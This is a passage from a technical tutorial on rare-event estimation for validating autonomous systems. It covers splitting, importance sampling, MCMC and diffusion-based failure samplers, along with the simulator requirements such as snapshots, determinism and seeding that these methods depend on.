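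OpenPilot failed in about one simulation in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. With 450 initial runs, splitting gave a variance up to ten times lower than plain Monte Carlo with the same total number of simulations. For events more common than one in a thousand, plain Monte Carlo was better. In the idealised theory, splitting is already better at a probability of one in ten. The threshold is lower in practice partly because each Markov chain move takes another complete simulation and the moved copies remain correlated. The reference value came from about 160,000 plain runs, which would contain only about 16 failures at this rate, so it has a relative error of about 25%.

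Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. The combined method had about a hundredth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo, even when plain Monte Carlo used as many simulations as both stages together. Splitting can therefore find the failures needed to build a proposal for importance sampling, although the proposal may also miss any failure mode that splitting misses.

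Many of the crashes happened in heavy rain or when the sun shone directly into the camera. In one, the vision software gave a highly uncertain position for the car ahead, but the planner didn't allow enough for the uncertainty and accelerated into that car. Most cars with OpenPilot also have radar, which the simulator did not model, so they might avoid some of these crashes.

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replace the hard thresholds between levels with gradual ones and use the method to compare two learned approaches to autonomous navigation. López and Azarbahram apply splitting to a learned simulator instead of a learned policy. They train a diffusion model to imitate a wireless network, then restart the model from intermediate states. This estimates the model's failure probability, which may differ from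 the real network's.

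## What must a simulator be able to do?

Multilevel splitting restarts runs partway through, which many simulators cannot do reliably. Importance sampling starts every run from the beginning, but the tester has to set the disturbances and know their exact probabilities. Other methods keep a run's disturbances as a list, change some entries and run the agent again. For these methods, the simulator has to give the same result whenever it receives the same list.

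| Method | Control over disturbances | Probabilities of disturbances | Cloning in mid-run | Repeatable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | No | No | No | No |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Exact | No | No |
| Splitting by restarting runs | Fresh draws only | No | Yes | Only if replay replaces cloning |
| Editing a stored list | Yes | Relative values are enough | No | Yes |

### Control over the disturbances

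Simulators often make their random choices internally, where the tester cannot set them or look up their probabilities. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a traffic manager drives the surrounding cars. According to *Reproduction of Real-World Scenarios in CARLA* (2025), users can set only the start and destination of these cars, so an adversary has only partial control over them.

O'Kelly and colleagues built their own simulator, partly because they needed to draw a new driving policy for the other cars before every run. The physics, graphics and driving software are separate programs that can run on different machines, since a desktop that can run ten physics simulations might run only one copy of the graphics engine. This design suits importance sampling, but splitting would have to save the state of every program at the same instant, along with any messages travelling between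 them.

For importance sampling, the simulator must be able to clear the agent's memory of earlier runs before each new run. Otherwise, the run's starting state depends on the proposal used for the previous run, and the importance weight does not correct for that.

### What a complete snapshot holds

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a run's complete state. López and Azarbahram state two requirements for splitting: the simulator must be able to resume from a saved state, and each restart must continue with its own independent randomness. A complete snapshot contains:

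- the physical state, including positions, velocities, the clock and the condition of motors and other actuators
- any numbers that the physics solver carries over from the previous step
- delayed commands and sensor readings that have not yet arrived
- the other agents, including unfinished plans such as a lane change
- events due later, such as a vehicle about to enter the road
- the random number generators, if the tester wants an exact repeat
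- the tested agent's own memory, such as its filters, the objects it is tracking, its current plan and the internal state of a recurrent neural network.

MuJoCo's *Simulation*, part of the documentation for a physics simulator popular in robotics, defines an "integration state" that holds every input to the next step. It includes the previous step's accelerations, which the solver uses as its first guess (a *warm start*). Omitting them from a saved state barely changes the next step, but small differences grow exponentially in many physical systems, so the restored run soon diverges from the original. This prevents exact replay but is usually acceptable for splitting, which needs its copies to diverge anyway. MuJoCo can also let motionless objects "sleep" to save computation. A tester who uses that option has to copy the simulator's entire data structure, because restoring only the integration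 state wakes them.

Some simulators save only part of their state. SUMO's *SaveAndLoad* lists what the traffic simulator leaves out of its saved states: the internal state of the lane-changing model and of some car-following models, exact positions in parking areas, and vehicles that have not yet departed, which the user must reload from the input files. A restored state may therefore lack information about a lane change that a car was about to make. CARLA's recorder can log positions, velocities, traffic lights and vehicle physics, but by default it keeps only what playback requires, and a recording of a car's movements does not include the memory of the software that drove it.

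### When the agent's memory is missing

Leaving out the agent's memory can badly bias a splitting estimate, as a variation on the five-state chain shows. In this version, the agent remembers its last move. It goes up with probability 0.3 immediately after an upward move and with probability 0.1, as before, otherwise. A real agent might behave this way if one bad sensor reading stays in its filter and distorts the next decision.

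Every run that reaches state 2 or 3 for the first time has just moved up. Suppose the snapshot saves the state number but not the memory, so that each copy starts as if its last move had been down.

| Stage | Chance of passing, full snapshot | Chance of passing, memory missing |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.323 | 0.129 |
| From 3 to 4 | 0.330 | 0.138 |
| Product | 0.0106 | 0.0018 |

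The estimate is six times too low. More runs would reduce its random error but not its bias, and in a longer chain each further level would lower it by another factor of about 2.4. The estimate can also be too high. If a car's tracking software restarts empty in each copy, it may miss a pedestrian it had been tracking for two seconds, and the copies then crash too often. If the tester restores the simulator but leaves the agent running, each copy inherits the memory of whichever run used the agent last.

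A tester can check a snapshot by saving a run partway through, letting it finish, then restoring the snapshot in a newly started program and finishing the run again with the same disturbances. If the simulator is deterministic, any difference between the two endings means that the snapshot is missing something. The test should include states close to failure, where the agent may use parts of its memory that it doesn't use in ordinary runs.

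### Copies need fresh randomness

In a deterministic simulator, clones that receive the same disturbances repeat one another exactly, so splitting gains nothing. Clones can get the same disturbances by accident if the snapshot includes the random number generators, because every clone then draws the same gusts. In the gust example with 4,500 runs per level, a failure could then appear at the last level only if one of the first 4,500 runs was already going to fail. There is a 96% chance that none was, in which case the estimate is zero.

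The tester therefore has to restore the snapshot and then give each clone a new *seed*, the number from which a random number generator computes its sequence. The new seed must determine every random choice made after that point. If the sensor noise changes but the other drivers make the same random choices in every clone, the clones stay partly alike, and the variance of the estimate is higher than it would be with the same number of independent runs.

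Random choices made before the branching point are part of the state, so each clone must keep them. In the simulator of O'Kelly and colleagues, for example, redrawing the other drivers' characteristics at that point could turn a cautious driver into a reckless one in the middle of a manoeuvre. If a simulator draws all its randomness at the start, every clone will repeat the same run. The tester then has to change the inputs and rerun the whole simulation, as Norden and colleagues did with OpenPilot.

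### Replaying the start of a run

Replay can replace cloning if the simulator is deterministic. To make a copy from step t, the tester reruns the simulation from the beginning with the recorded disturbances up to t, then switches to new ones. The agent receives the same observations and so rebuilds its memory, which removes the risk of an incomplete snapshot.

Replay takes more computing time than cloning. In a run of T steps, a clone made at step t needs T − t further steps, while replay needs all T. In adaptive multilevel splitting, every copy continues to the end, so replay takes one complete run per copy. The earlier time estimate for splitting on the truck simulator counted every copy as a complete run, so it already covers replay, and cloning would take less time.

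With fixed levels, each run stops as soon as it reaches the next level, so replay takes relatively more computation. Suppose K levels divide a run of T steps into equal stretches of T/K steps. Cloning simulates each stretch once, but replay has to simulate k stretches to complete the kth. Replay therefore simulates 1 + 2 + … + K stretches instead of K, which is (K + 1)/2 times as many. That is 3 times as many with five levels and 10.5 times as many with twenty. If runs branch at every step, replay's computation grows with the square of the run's length, and 1,000 steps of progress take about 500,000 steps of simulation.

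Recording the disturbances is safer than recording only the seed, because a seed reproduces them only if the program draws the same random numbers in the same order. A single extra draw shifts all the later ones. TorchSim, which simulates many systems of atoms in one batch, uses one random number generator for the whole batch, so removing one system changes the trajectories of the others. ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* describes how robot simulations can avoid this problem by giving each parallel environment its own generator or by storing a copy of the environment's state.

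### How repeatable simulators are in practice

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much positions in the CARLA simulator vary between repeats of the same scene. They ran each of six scenes 1,000 times with a fixed time step, with cars and pedestrians following fixed paths at a T-junction. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processor and graphics card by up to 95%. The table gives the standard deviation of position between repeats, for the moment and the car or pedestrian where it was largest.

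| Scene | All conditions | Before any collision, load at most 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In the scene where a car hit the pedestrian, the other car also began to deviate about five seconds after the collision, although it was not involved. Chance and colleagues recommend ending each test at the collision, which loses no needed data if the collision is the failure event. Giving the simulator a higher priority on the processor reduced the deviations under load but did not eliminate them. The study did not include driving software, which can add its own variation.

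Large deviations can also be rare. In early trials, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly and three differed by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who runs only 100 repeats has a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation, even though such deviations are 300 times as common as a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁵.

If a replay diverges from the original run, the copy starts from a different state from the one that passed the level, and the proof that splitting is unbiased no longer applies. The tester should therefore compare the replayed state with the recorded one before branching. Importance sampling is less sensitive to variation between runs, because variation that the adversary does not control cancels out of the weight. But if the load on the computer shifts the simulated cars by several centimetres, the measured failure rate depends partly on how many simulations the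 tester runs at once.

Chance and colleagues tested CARLA 0.9.6. According to a release note from CARLA (2020), version 0.9.11 made the traffic manager deterministic when given a seed and removed random variation from the animation of pedestrians after a collision. The traffic manager is deterministic only in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the connected program at every step. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* adds that a simulation cannot repeat itself precisely if its time step varies with the speed of the computer, because rounding errors in the step lengths accumulate. The driving simulator BeamNG has a mode that fixes the time step, but BeamNG's *Deterministic Mode* warns that other sources of variation remain in some scenarios.

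Graphics processors are another source of variation between runs. Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A fixed order gives the same rounding every time, but a graphics processor may schedule its work differently on each run. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* covers a robot simulator that runs on such processors. Rigid objects move identically from run to run on the same hardware and software version, but changing simulation settings during a run can alter the order of operations and make runs diverge. The simulator does not guarantee identical motion for cloth and other soft objects.

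Isaac Lab's *Known Issues* explains that parallel copies with the same starting state and actions can also differ because they sit at different distances from the coordinate origin. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent steps of about 0.0001 mm one metre from the origin, but only about 0.06 mm at 1,000 metres.

Such tiny differences matter most when objects touch, because contact quickly amplifies them. MuJoCo guarantees exact repetition only within a single version. A stored list of disturbances that made a robot fall may therefore no longer make it fall after an update, even if the robot's policy has not changed.

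### Snapshots for software agents

When the agent is a program that uses a computer, the snapshot must include the files, the memory of every running program and the connections between them. Docker, which packages programs in isolated *containers*, cannot clone a container while it runs. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can. Its clones share the original's memory, and the system copies a piece of memory only when one of them changes it.

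Guo and colleagues tested live cloning on a chip-design program. Saving a session to disk and loading it into a new copy took 86.5 seconds, while live cloning took 1.03 seconds. At those speeds, making the 13,000 copies in the splitting example would take 13 days with saving and loading, but less than four hours with live cloning. Six clones of a larger session used 40.9 GB of memory after diverging, while six separately loaded copies used 62.4 GB. Guo and colleagues suggest that robot simulators could also benefit from cloning mid-run.

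Dong (2026) reports that DeltaBox takes an average of 1.86 milliseconds to return a container to an earlier state. Successive states differ only slightly, and DeltaBox saves time by not duplicating the parts they share. According to Guo and colleagues, it requires changes to the operating system's kernel, which are often not allowed on shared computers.

Live cloning also copies the random number generators, so each clone still needs a new seed. It does not copy anything outside the container. If the agent in one clone deletes a record from a database on another server, the next clone starts without that record. The tester can avoid this by placing a test version of the database inside the container.

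Replay is harder when a language model chooses the actions. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* describes a fully deterministic mode in verl, a library for training such models, but this mode typically lowers throughput by 10–30% and does not support agents that act over several turns. A tester can instead record the model's outputs and feed them back during replay, so only the agent's tools and surroundings have to behave identically.

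## How can one sample only the trajectories that fail?

If runs are repeatable, a tester can store a failing run as a list of disturbances, edit the list and run the agent again. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) is a way of choosing and accepting such edits so that the resulting runs are samples from the failure distribution:

π(τ) = F(τ) p(τ) / p

As before, F(τ) is 1 for a failing trajectory and 0 for a safe one.

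Samples from this distribution show which failures would be common in normal operation and what precedes them. In the gust example, the average gust in a failing run is 1.00, but the gusts vary almost as much as usual, and about three of the twenty still push left. The aircraft usually fails because of a steady rightward bias across the gusts, and rarely because of one or two violent ones.

### Accepting and rejecting edits

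The *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* starts from a failing run with disturbances x and repeats four steps:

1. Propose an edited list x′ at random, with a known probability q(x′ | x).
2. Run the agent with x′.
3. If the run is safe, keep x. If it fails, move to x′ with probability min(1, p(x′) q(x | x′) / [p(x) q(x′ | x)]), and otherwise keep x.
4. Record the current list as a sample, even if it has not changed.

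Suppose the gusts in the current run add up to 20.0, and the edit changes one gust of 1.2 by a random amount that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the two q terms cancel. If the new value is 0.7, the sum is 19.5, which still exceeds the limit of 19.07. The new list is more probable than the old one, so the tester accepts it. If the new value is 1.8, the run also fails, but the density ratio is exp(−(1.8² − 1.2²)/2) ≈ 0.41, so the tester accepts the new list with that probability. If the new value is 0.1, the sum drops to 18.9, so the run is safe and the tester keeps the old list.

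The rule works because, once the samples follow the failure distribution, moves between any two failing runs occur equally often in both directions, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Moves from x to x′ occur in proportion to the smaller of p(x) q(x′ | x) and p(x′) q(x | x′), and swapping x and x′ doesn't change that quantity. The unknown failure probability p cancels from the acceptance ratio.

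Successive samples resemble each other, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent failures, by an amount that depends on the edits.

### Choosing the edits

An *independent proposal* replaces the whole run with a fresh one from a learned adversary. The acceptance probability is min(1, w′/w), where w and w′ are the importance weights of the old and new runs. Delecki and colleagues use this rule to train SPAIS. Independent proposals work only if the adversary is already good. In the gust example, a chain whose current run only just fails accepts 9% of proposals from an adversary that adds 0.954 to every gust. If the adversary adds 2 instead, the chain accepts about one proposal in 640,000.

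Small edits don't require a good adversary, but the obvious edit, adding a little noise to every disturbance, works badly when there are many disturbances. With 1,000 gusts, adding noise with standard deviation 0.5 to each typically lowers the nominal density by a factor of about 10⁵⁴, so the chain almost never moves. The noise has to shrink as the number of disturbances grows, so each move changes very little.

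Cotter, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *MCMC Methods for Functions*, study a remedy called the *preconditioned Crank–Nicolson* (pCN) move. For standard normal disturbances it is

x′ = √(1 − β²) x + βξ

where ξ is a fresh draw from the nominal model and β, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. Shrinking x before adding the noise keeps the variance at 1, because (1 − β²) + β² = 1. The move preserves the nominal model exactly, so the ratio in step 3 is always 1 and the tester accepts every edited run that fails. From a gust run that only just fails, a move with β = 0.5 gives another failure 13% of the time, whether the run has twenty gusts or a thousand.

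Another remedy is to accept or reject the change to each disturbance separately, using only that disturbance's density ratio. The tester then combines the results into one list, runs the agent once, and keeps the new list if the agent fails. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, proves that this component-wise rule preserves the failure distribution if the disturbances are independent under the nominal model. Zuev also reports that accepting 30–50% of the combined lists is nearly optimal. According to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), engineers adopted this version because the original Metropolis algorithm produced almost identical successive samples in high dimensions.

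Chemists use *shooting moves* in transition path sampling, a method for studying reactions that seldom happen. In the simplest version, the tester picks a random moment in a failing run, keeps everything before it, and draws new disturbances from the nominal model for the rest. The new run replaces the old one if it also fails, which happens with probability V(s), the failure value function at the chosen state. In the gust example, restarting from a sum of 18.5 with one gust left produces another failure 28% of the time but changes only that gust. Restarting halfway, from a sum of 9.54, changes ten gusts but produces a failure only 0.13% of the time. Many molecular simulations can also run backwards from the chosen moment, which lets chemists redraw the earlier part. Most driving simulators can't run backwards, but a tester can redraw a block of disturbances in the middle and replay the rest.

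### Following the gradient

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* makes longer moves by treating the list of disturbances as the position of a ball on a landscape where lower ground means higher probability. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for several steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. The path depends on the slope of the landscape, so the tester must differentiate the score with respect to every disturbance, through both the simulator and the policy.

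The failure indicator is flat except for a jump at the failure limit, so its slope cannot guide sampling. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) replaces the indicator with a narrow bell curve over each run's distance from failure. Safe runs then have a small positive density that rises towards the limit, so some of the sampled runs are safe.

The tests covered three systems, with between 10,000 and 30,000 samples for each. Under Hamiltonian sampling, 98% of samples failed for an inverted pendulum, 78% for a car approaching a pedestrian and 16% for a lunar lander. Under plain Monte Carlo, the shares were 0.3%, 0.05% and 0.003%. Each Hamiltonian sample took between 11 and 29 times as long to compute as a plain Monte Carlo sample.

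The samples also showed how the lander crashes. In the most likely failures, the altitude reading is slightly too low early in the descent and then too high when the lander should increase its thrust. In some of the car's failures, the pedestrian walked into the car after it had stopped, so it is debatable whether those runs should count as failures of the car.

### From samples to a failure rate

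Samples from the failure distribution alone don't determine the failure rate p. Suppose an independent backup system rescues nine out of ten failing runs at random. The remaining failures have the same distribution as before, but p is ten times smaller.

To find p, the tester needs a ladder of targets between the nominal model and the failure distribution. Let ρ₀ be the nominal density and ρ_K the nominal density multiplied by the failure indicator, with gradually stricter versions in between. The *normalising constant* Z_k is the integral of ρ_k over all disturbances, so Z₀ is 1 and Z_K is p. Therefore

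p = Z₁/Z₀ × Z₂/Z₁ × … × Z_K/Z_{K−1}

Each ratio is moderate, and the tester can estimate it from samples at neighbouring levels.

*Subset simulation*, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed for buildings and bridges in earthquakes, uses failure thresholds like other forms of splitting, so each ratio is the fraction of samples that pass the next threshold. In the gust example with 1,000 runs per level, the tester keeps the 100 runs with the largest sums and uses component-wise moves to extend each into a chain of ten. The top 100 of the new thousand start the next level. The thresholds for the sum are about 5.7, 10.4, 13.8 and 16.6, and at the last level about a tenth of the runs exceed 19.07. This takes 4,600 runs. The relative error would be about 21% if the samples were independent, but it is higher because they resemble one another.

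Zuev tried the method on almost the same problem, a sum of 1,000 standard normal variables. Over 100 repetitions with 3,000 samples per level, the average estimate nearly matched the true probability. Plain Monte Carlo with the same total number of samples began to break down for probabilities below 10⁻⁵. In another test, with two variables and a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, one run with 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) replaces the random-walk moves in subset simulation with Hamiltonian ones.

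*Bridge sampling* estimates each ratio from the samples at both levels:

Z_k/Z_{k−1} = (average of √(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}) at level k−1) / (average of √(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k) at level k)

The top average equals the integral of √(ρ_{k−1}ρ_k) divided by Z_{k−1}, and the bottom average equals the same integral divided by Z_k, so their ratio is Z_k/Z_{k−1}. With hard thresholds, the bottom average is 1 and the top average is the fraction of samples that pass, which is the subset simulation estimate. Bridge sampling therefore differs from subset simulation only when the levels are gradual.

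### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues combine bridge sampling with Hamiltonian moves and a normalizing flow. They replace the hard threshold with an *exponential barrier*. If m is the margin by which a run stays safe, and 0 for a run that fails, then

ρ_k(x) = p(x) exp(−β_k m(x))

This β_k sets the strictness of the level and is unrelated to the step size in the pCN move. With β = 0 the target is the nominal model, and as β grows the target approaches the failure distribution. The barrier has a slope wherever a run is safe, so Hamiltonian moves can follow it towards failure. The method then works as follows:

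1. Draw N runs from the nominal model.
2. Choose the next β as large as possible while the estimated ratio Z_{k+1}/Z_k stays at or above a set value. Sinha and colleagues used 0.3, which gives about ten levels for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. A second condition keeps the last level from overshooting.
3. Resample the runs in proportion to ρ_{k+1}/ρ_k, so that runs closer to failure have more copies, and vary each copy with several Hamiltonian moves.
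4. Train a normalizing flow to map the new samples to a standard normal distribution.
5. Estimate Z_{k+1}/Z_k by bridge sampling on the mapped samples, and return to step 2 until enough of the runs fail.
6. Multiply the ratios together, and multiply the result by the fraction of the final runs that fail.

The mapping, called *warping*, has two benefits. It makes the cloud of points rounder, and Hamiltonian moves travel more easily through a round cloud than through a thin, curved one. It also makes neighbouring levels overlap more, which reduces the error of the bridge estimate. Warping does not change the normalising constants, because the flow's effect on volume is known exactly.

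Sinha and colleagues prove that if the number of samples N is large and the chains mix well, the relative mean-square error is at most 2KD/N. K is the number of levels, and D is an upper limit on 1/G², where G measures the overlap between neighbouring levels and equals 1 if they are identical. With ten levels, 1,000 samples and D = 1.5, the bound is 0.03, which corresponds to a relative error of about 17%.

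They compared the method with plain Monte Carlo, with a version of splitting that varies its copies by MCMC moves, and with bridge sampling without the flow. On each problem, all methods used the same number of simulations, between 71,000 and 111,000. The table gives the relative mean-square error over ten trials, next to 1/(pN), the predicted value for plain Monte Carlo.

| Problem | p | Monte Carlo, predicted | Monte Carlo, measured | Splitting | Bridge without flow | Neural bridge |
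|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test formula, 2 inputs | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| MountainCar, 2 inputs | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Rocket 1, 100 inputs | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2, 100 inputs | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Attention racer, 24 inputs | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.44 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
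| World-model racer, 24 inputs | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

For the two racers, the errors include only the variance, because even the reference values, from 2 million plain runs each, were uncertain.

In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Sinha and colleagues tested a neural network controller that other researchers had formally proved to succeed from a range of starting positions at zero velocity. With a small random starting velocity added, the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures form thin, sharply curved strips in the plane of position and velocity. Large random moves leave a strip, while small ones keep each copy close to its parent, so the splitting estimate depended heavily on which early runs happened to survive. Restarting runs midway would not have helped, because nothing is random after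 the start. Gradients reduced the estimate's error a little, and the flow reduced it much more.

Splitting probably gave no advantage over plain Monte Carlo on MountainCar, but the results don't establish that it was twice as bad, as the measured errors suggest. There were only ten trials, and plain Monte Carlo's error was lower than the predicted 0.62.

In the rocket test, both rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target in random wind, and the required failure rate was 10⁻⁵. Only neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that the better rocket missed this requirement. Engineers could use that result to decide whether to enlarge the landing pad or redesign the rocket. The worse rocket failed ten times as often, but its failures were more alike.

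The two racing programs had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one failed badly about two and a half times as often. The simulator's graphics engine provided no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues calculated them from a Gaussian process fitted to earlier runs.

### Moving between failure modes

A chain can sample one failure mode well and never reach another. Suppose the aircraft in the gust example can fail to the left or the right. A pCN move from a typical rightward failure has at most a one in 100,000 chance of producing a leftward one, whatever the step size. A chain of a few thousand moves starting from one would almost certainly contain only rightward failures.

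Starting many chains from different places can find more modes. Delecki and colleagues used 30 chains for the lunar lander because it had several isolated modes, and chose each starting point with a separate search. But if chains of equal length never leave their modes, the share of samples in each mode depends on where the chains started. With nine chains on the right and one on the left, 90% of the samples are rightward failures, although only half of all failures are rightward.

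A ladder of levels handles this better because the initial runs come from the nominal model, where left and right are connected. Each side then keeps roughly its proper share of the runs as the target tightens. A small mode can still disappear by chance at an early level, and later moves are unlikely to recover it.

*Parallel tempering* keeps a chain running at every level and lets neighbouring levels swap runs. With the exponential barrier, the tester accepts a swap between levels i and j with probability

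min(1, exp[(β_i − β_j)(m_i − m_j)])

where m_i and m_j are the two runs' safety margins. If a strict level with β = 3 holds a failing run and a relaxed level with β = 1 holds a run with a margin of 0.5, this is exp(−1), or 37%. A run can therefore move up to the relaxed levels, cross to the other side and come back down. It helps only if the relaxed levels connect the modes and the score gives some warning of each one.

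### Learning to generate failures

A diffusion model avoids the chain by learning to generate failures directly. In the method Delecki and colleagues tested on the lunar lander and the F-16, described earlier, the model takes a desired score as an input. In each round, the model generates disturbances for scores between the current threshold and failure. The simulator computes the scores these disturbances produce, and the model trains on all runs so far that are past the threshold. On a two-dimensional test problem, a version without the score input needed eight rounds instead of four.

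In the cross-entropy example, unweighted training made the proposal drift. The score input reduces that problem here, because selecting runs by score does not change the distribution of runs with the same score. But the model has to extrapolate towards failure, and no weights or acceptance step corrects its mistakes. The tester can check the samples only by comparing them with true failures, which take a lot of computation to collect. Collecting them for the lander took 2 billion plain runs, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

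The generated lander failures fell into two modes. Roughly constant errors in the observed position and orientation made the lander drift to one side or the other, much as a steady bias pushes the aircraft past its limit in the gust example.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* extends the method to traffic whose starting conditions vary. A car crosses a junction while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions, and the model generates sensor errors to suit the two vehicles' starting positions and speeds. In the table, coverage is the share of true failures that have at least one generated failure nearby.

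| Other vehicle comes from | Failure probability | Generated runs that fail | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 80% | no failures found |
| West | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 90% | 48% |

The model helped most where failures were rarest. From the north, it produced failures only about six times as often as the nominal model, and from the west, it missed more than half the range of failures.

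These models are slow because they take 1,000 denoising steps to generate each sample. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains faster models to imitate them. The faster models' samples had density and coverage close to those of the original models for three of the four directions.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) starts from a diffusion model of both the inputs and the system's behaviour. It multiplies the model's density by exp(βS), where S is a learned score that is higher for runs closer to failure. The resulting distribution has the same form as the exponential barrier. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues prove that it has the smallest KL divergence from the original model among all distributions with at least a given average score. Their aim is falsification, so the original model need not match normal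 operation. The method's samples can therefore expose failures without showing how common each one is.

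## How does the error grow with the number of steps and disturbance variables?

In the gust example, importance sampling works equally well for short and long runs. The failure limit grows with √T, so the right push for T gusts is 4.265/√T per gust. With this push, the relative variance is 4.8 per run, so about 480 runs give a relative error of 10%, whether each run has 20 gusts or 2,000.

This holds only if the adversary draws every other disturbance variable from the nominal model. Suppose each step also has a vertical gust y, which follows a standard normal distribution under the nominal model and does not affect the sideways drift. The adversary should draw y from that distribution, but it has learned to use a mean of ε = 0.1 instead of zero.

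The importance weight now contains an extra ratio, exp(−εy + ε²/2), for every step. The variance depends on the squared weight, so what matters is the average of the squared ratio. As in the earlier calculation, one of the two factors turns the proposal back into the nominal model, under which exp(−εy) averages exp(ε²/2):

average squared ratio under the proposal = average ratio under the nominal model = exp(ε²/2) × exp(ε²/2) = exp(ε²)

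The vertical gusts are independent of one another and of the outcome, so over T steps these factors together multiply the second moment (the relative variance plus 1) by exp(ε²T), which here is exp(0.01T).

| Steps | Correct sideways push per gust | Factor on the second moment | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.954 | 1.2 | 610 |
| 200 | 0.302 | 7.4 | 4,200 |
| 2,000 | 0.095 | 5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

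Plain Monte Carlo needs 10⁷ runs regardless of their length, so using this adversary is worse than using none once a run has more than about 975 steps. The error at each step adds only 1% to the second moment, but over 2,000 steps this compounds to a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, which is over 400 million. The same happens with errors in the sideways gusts if they cancel in the sum, such as +0.1 at one step and −0.1 at the next.

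To keep the factor below 2, the error per step must stay below about 0.19 with 20 steps, 0.06 with 200 and 0.02 with 2,000. Yang and colleagues describe the same accumulation in language models, where modest differences at each word can produce extreme weights over a long output.

### Errors from too few failures

A tester who estimates the mean of each disturbance from 100 failing runs should expect an error of 0.1 in each mean, since the standard error is 1/√100. With n equally weighted failures, the average squared error in each variable is 1/n. With d variables, these errors multiply the second moment by about exp(d/n), so the number of failures used for fitting has to grow in proportion to d to keep that factor constant.

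The worst case is an adversary centred on a single observed failure. With only twenty gusts, the accidental features of that run multiply the second moment by about exp(19), or 2 × 10⁸. Li and Wang (2026), in *A practical stratified importance sampling strategy for extremely rare event estimation*, warn that in high dimensions even a slight shift of the proposal's centre can make it cover the failures poorly. Their method therefore ends with an optimisation that moves each centre from a sampled failure to a nearby point of highest nominal probability, which removes the accidental features.

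Fitting the spread takes even more data. A full covariance matrix for 200 gusts has 20,100 separate entries. If a tester estimates it from 1,000 failures, the estimated variance in the most underestimated direction is only about 0.3 times the true variance. This is below the limit of one half given earlier, so the estimate of the failure rate can have infinite variance even if the centre is exactly right.

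The cross-entropy example avoided this problem by fitting one push shared by all gusts. A shared parameter pools information from all steps, but it cannot represent a disturbance that matters at only one step.

### Most of the probability is far from the most likely failure

These errors are easy to make because of the geometry of high-dimensional normal distributions. The density of a standard normal vector is highest at the origin, but almost no samples fall near it because there is far more volume further out. With 1,000 gusts, the vector's length (the square root of the sum of squares) is nearly always close to √1000, or 31.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

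The most likely failure, a thousand equal gusts of 0.135, has a length of 4.265. Typical failures have a length of about 31.9, almost the same as that of ordinary safe runs, and are about 31.6 away from the most likely failure. They share its slight rightward bias but otherwise look like noise.

An adversary that concentrates on the neighbourhood of the most likely failure therefore misses nearly all the other failures. Even a small change in the proposal's spread can greatly increase the second moment. If the proposal has standard deviation σ instead of 1 in a direction that does not affect failure, the second moment is multiplied by σ²/√(2σ² − 1). A standard deviation 10% too small multiplies it by 1.029 for each such direction, or about 2 × 10¹² for a thousand directions, while one 10% too large multiplies it by about 4 × 10⁶ for a thousand. Au and Beck, who developed subset simulation,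 drew engineers' attention to the breakdown of importance sampling in high dimensions in 2003.

The error therefore depends on how many directions the tester changes, and how accurately, rather than on how many variables there are. Agapiou and colleagues study problems in which measurements update a prior distribution, and they use a related quantity, the *intrinsic dimension*, to reflect how many directions the measurements substantially inform. In the gust example, the only direction that matters is the sum, however many gusts there are.

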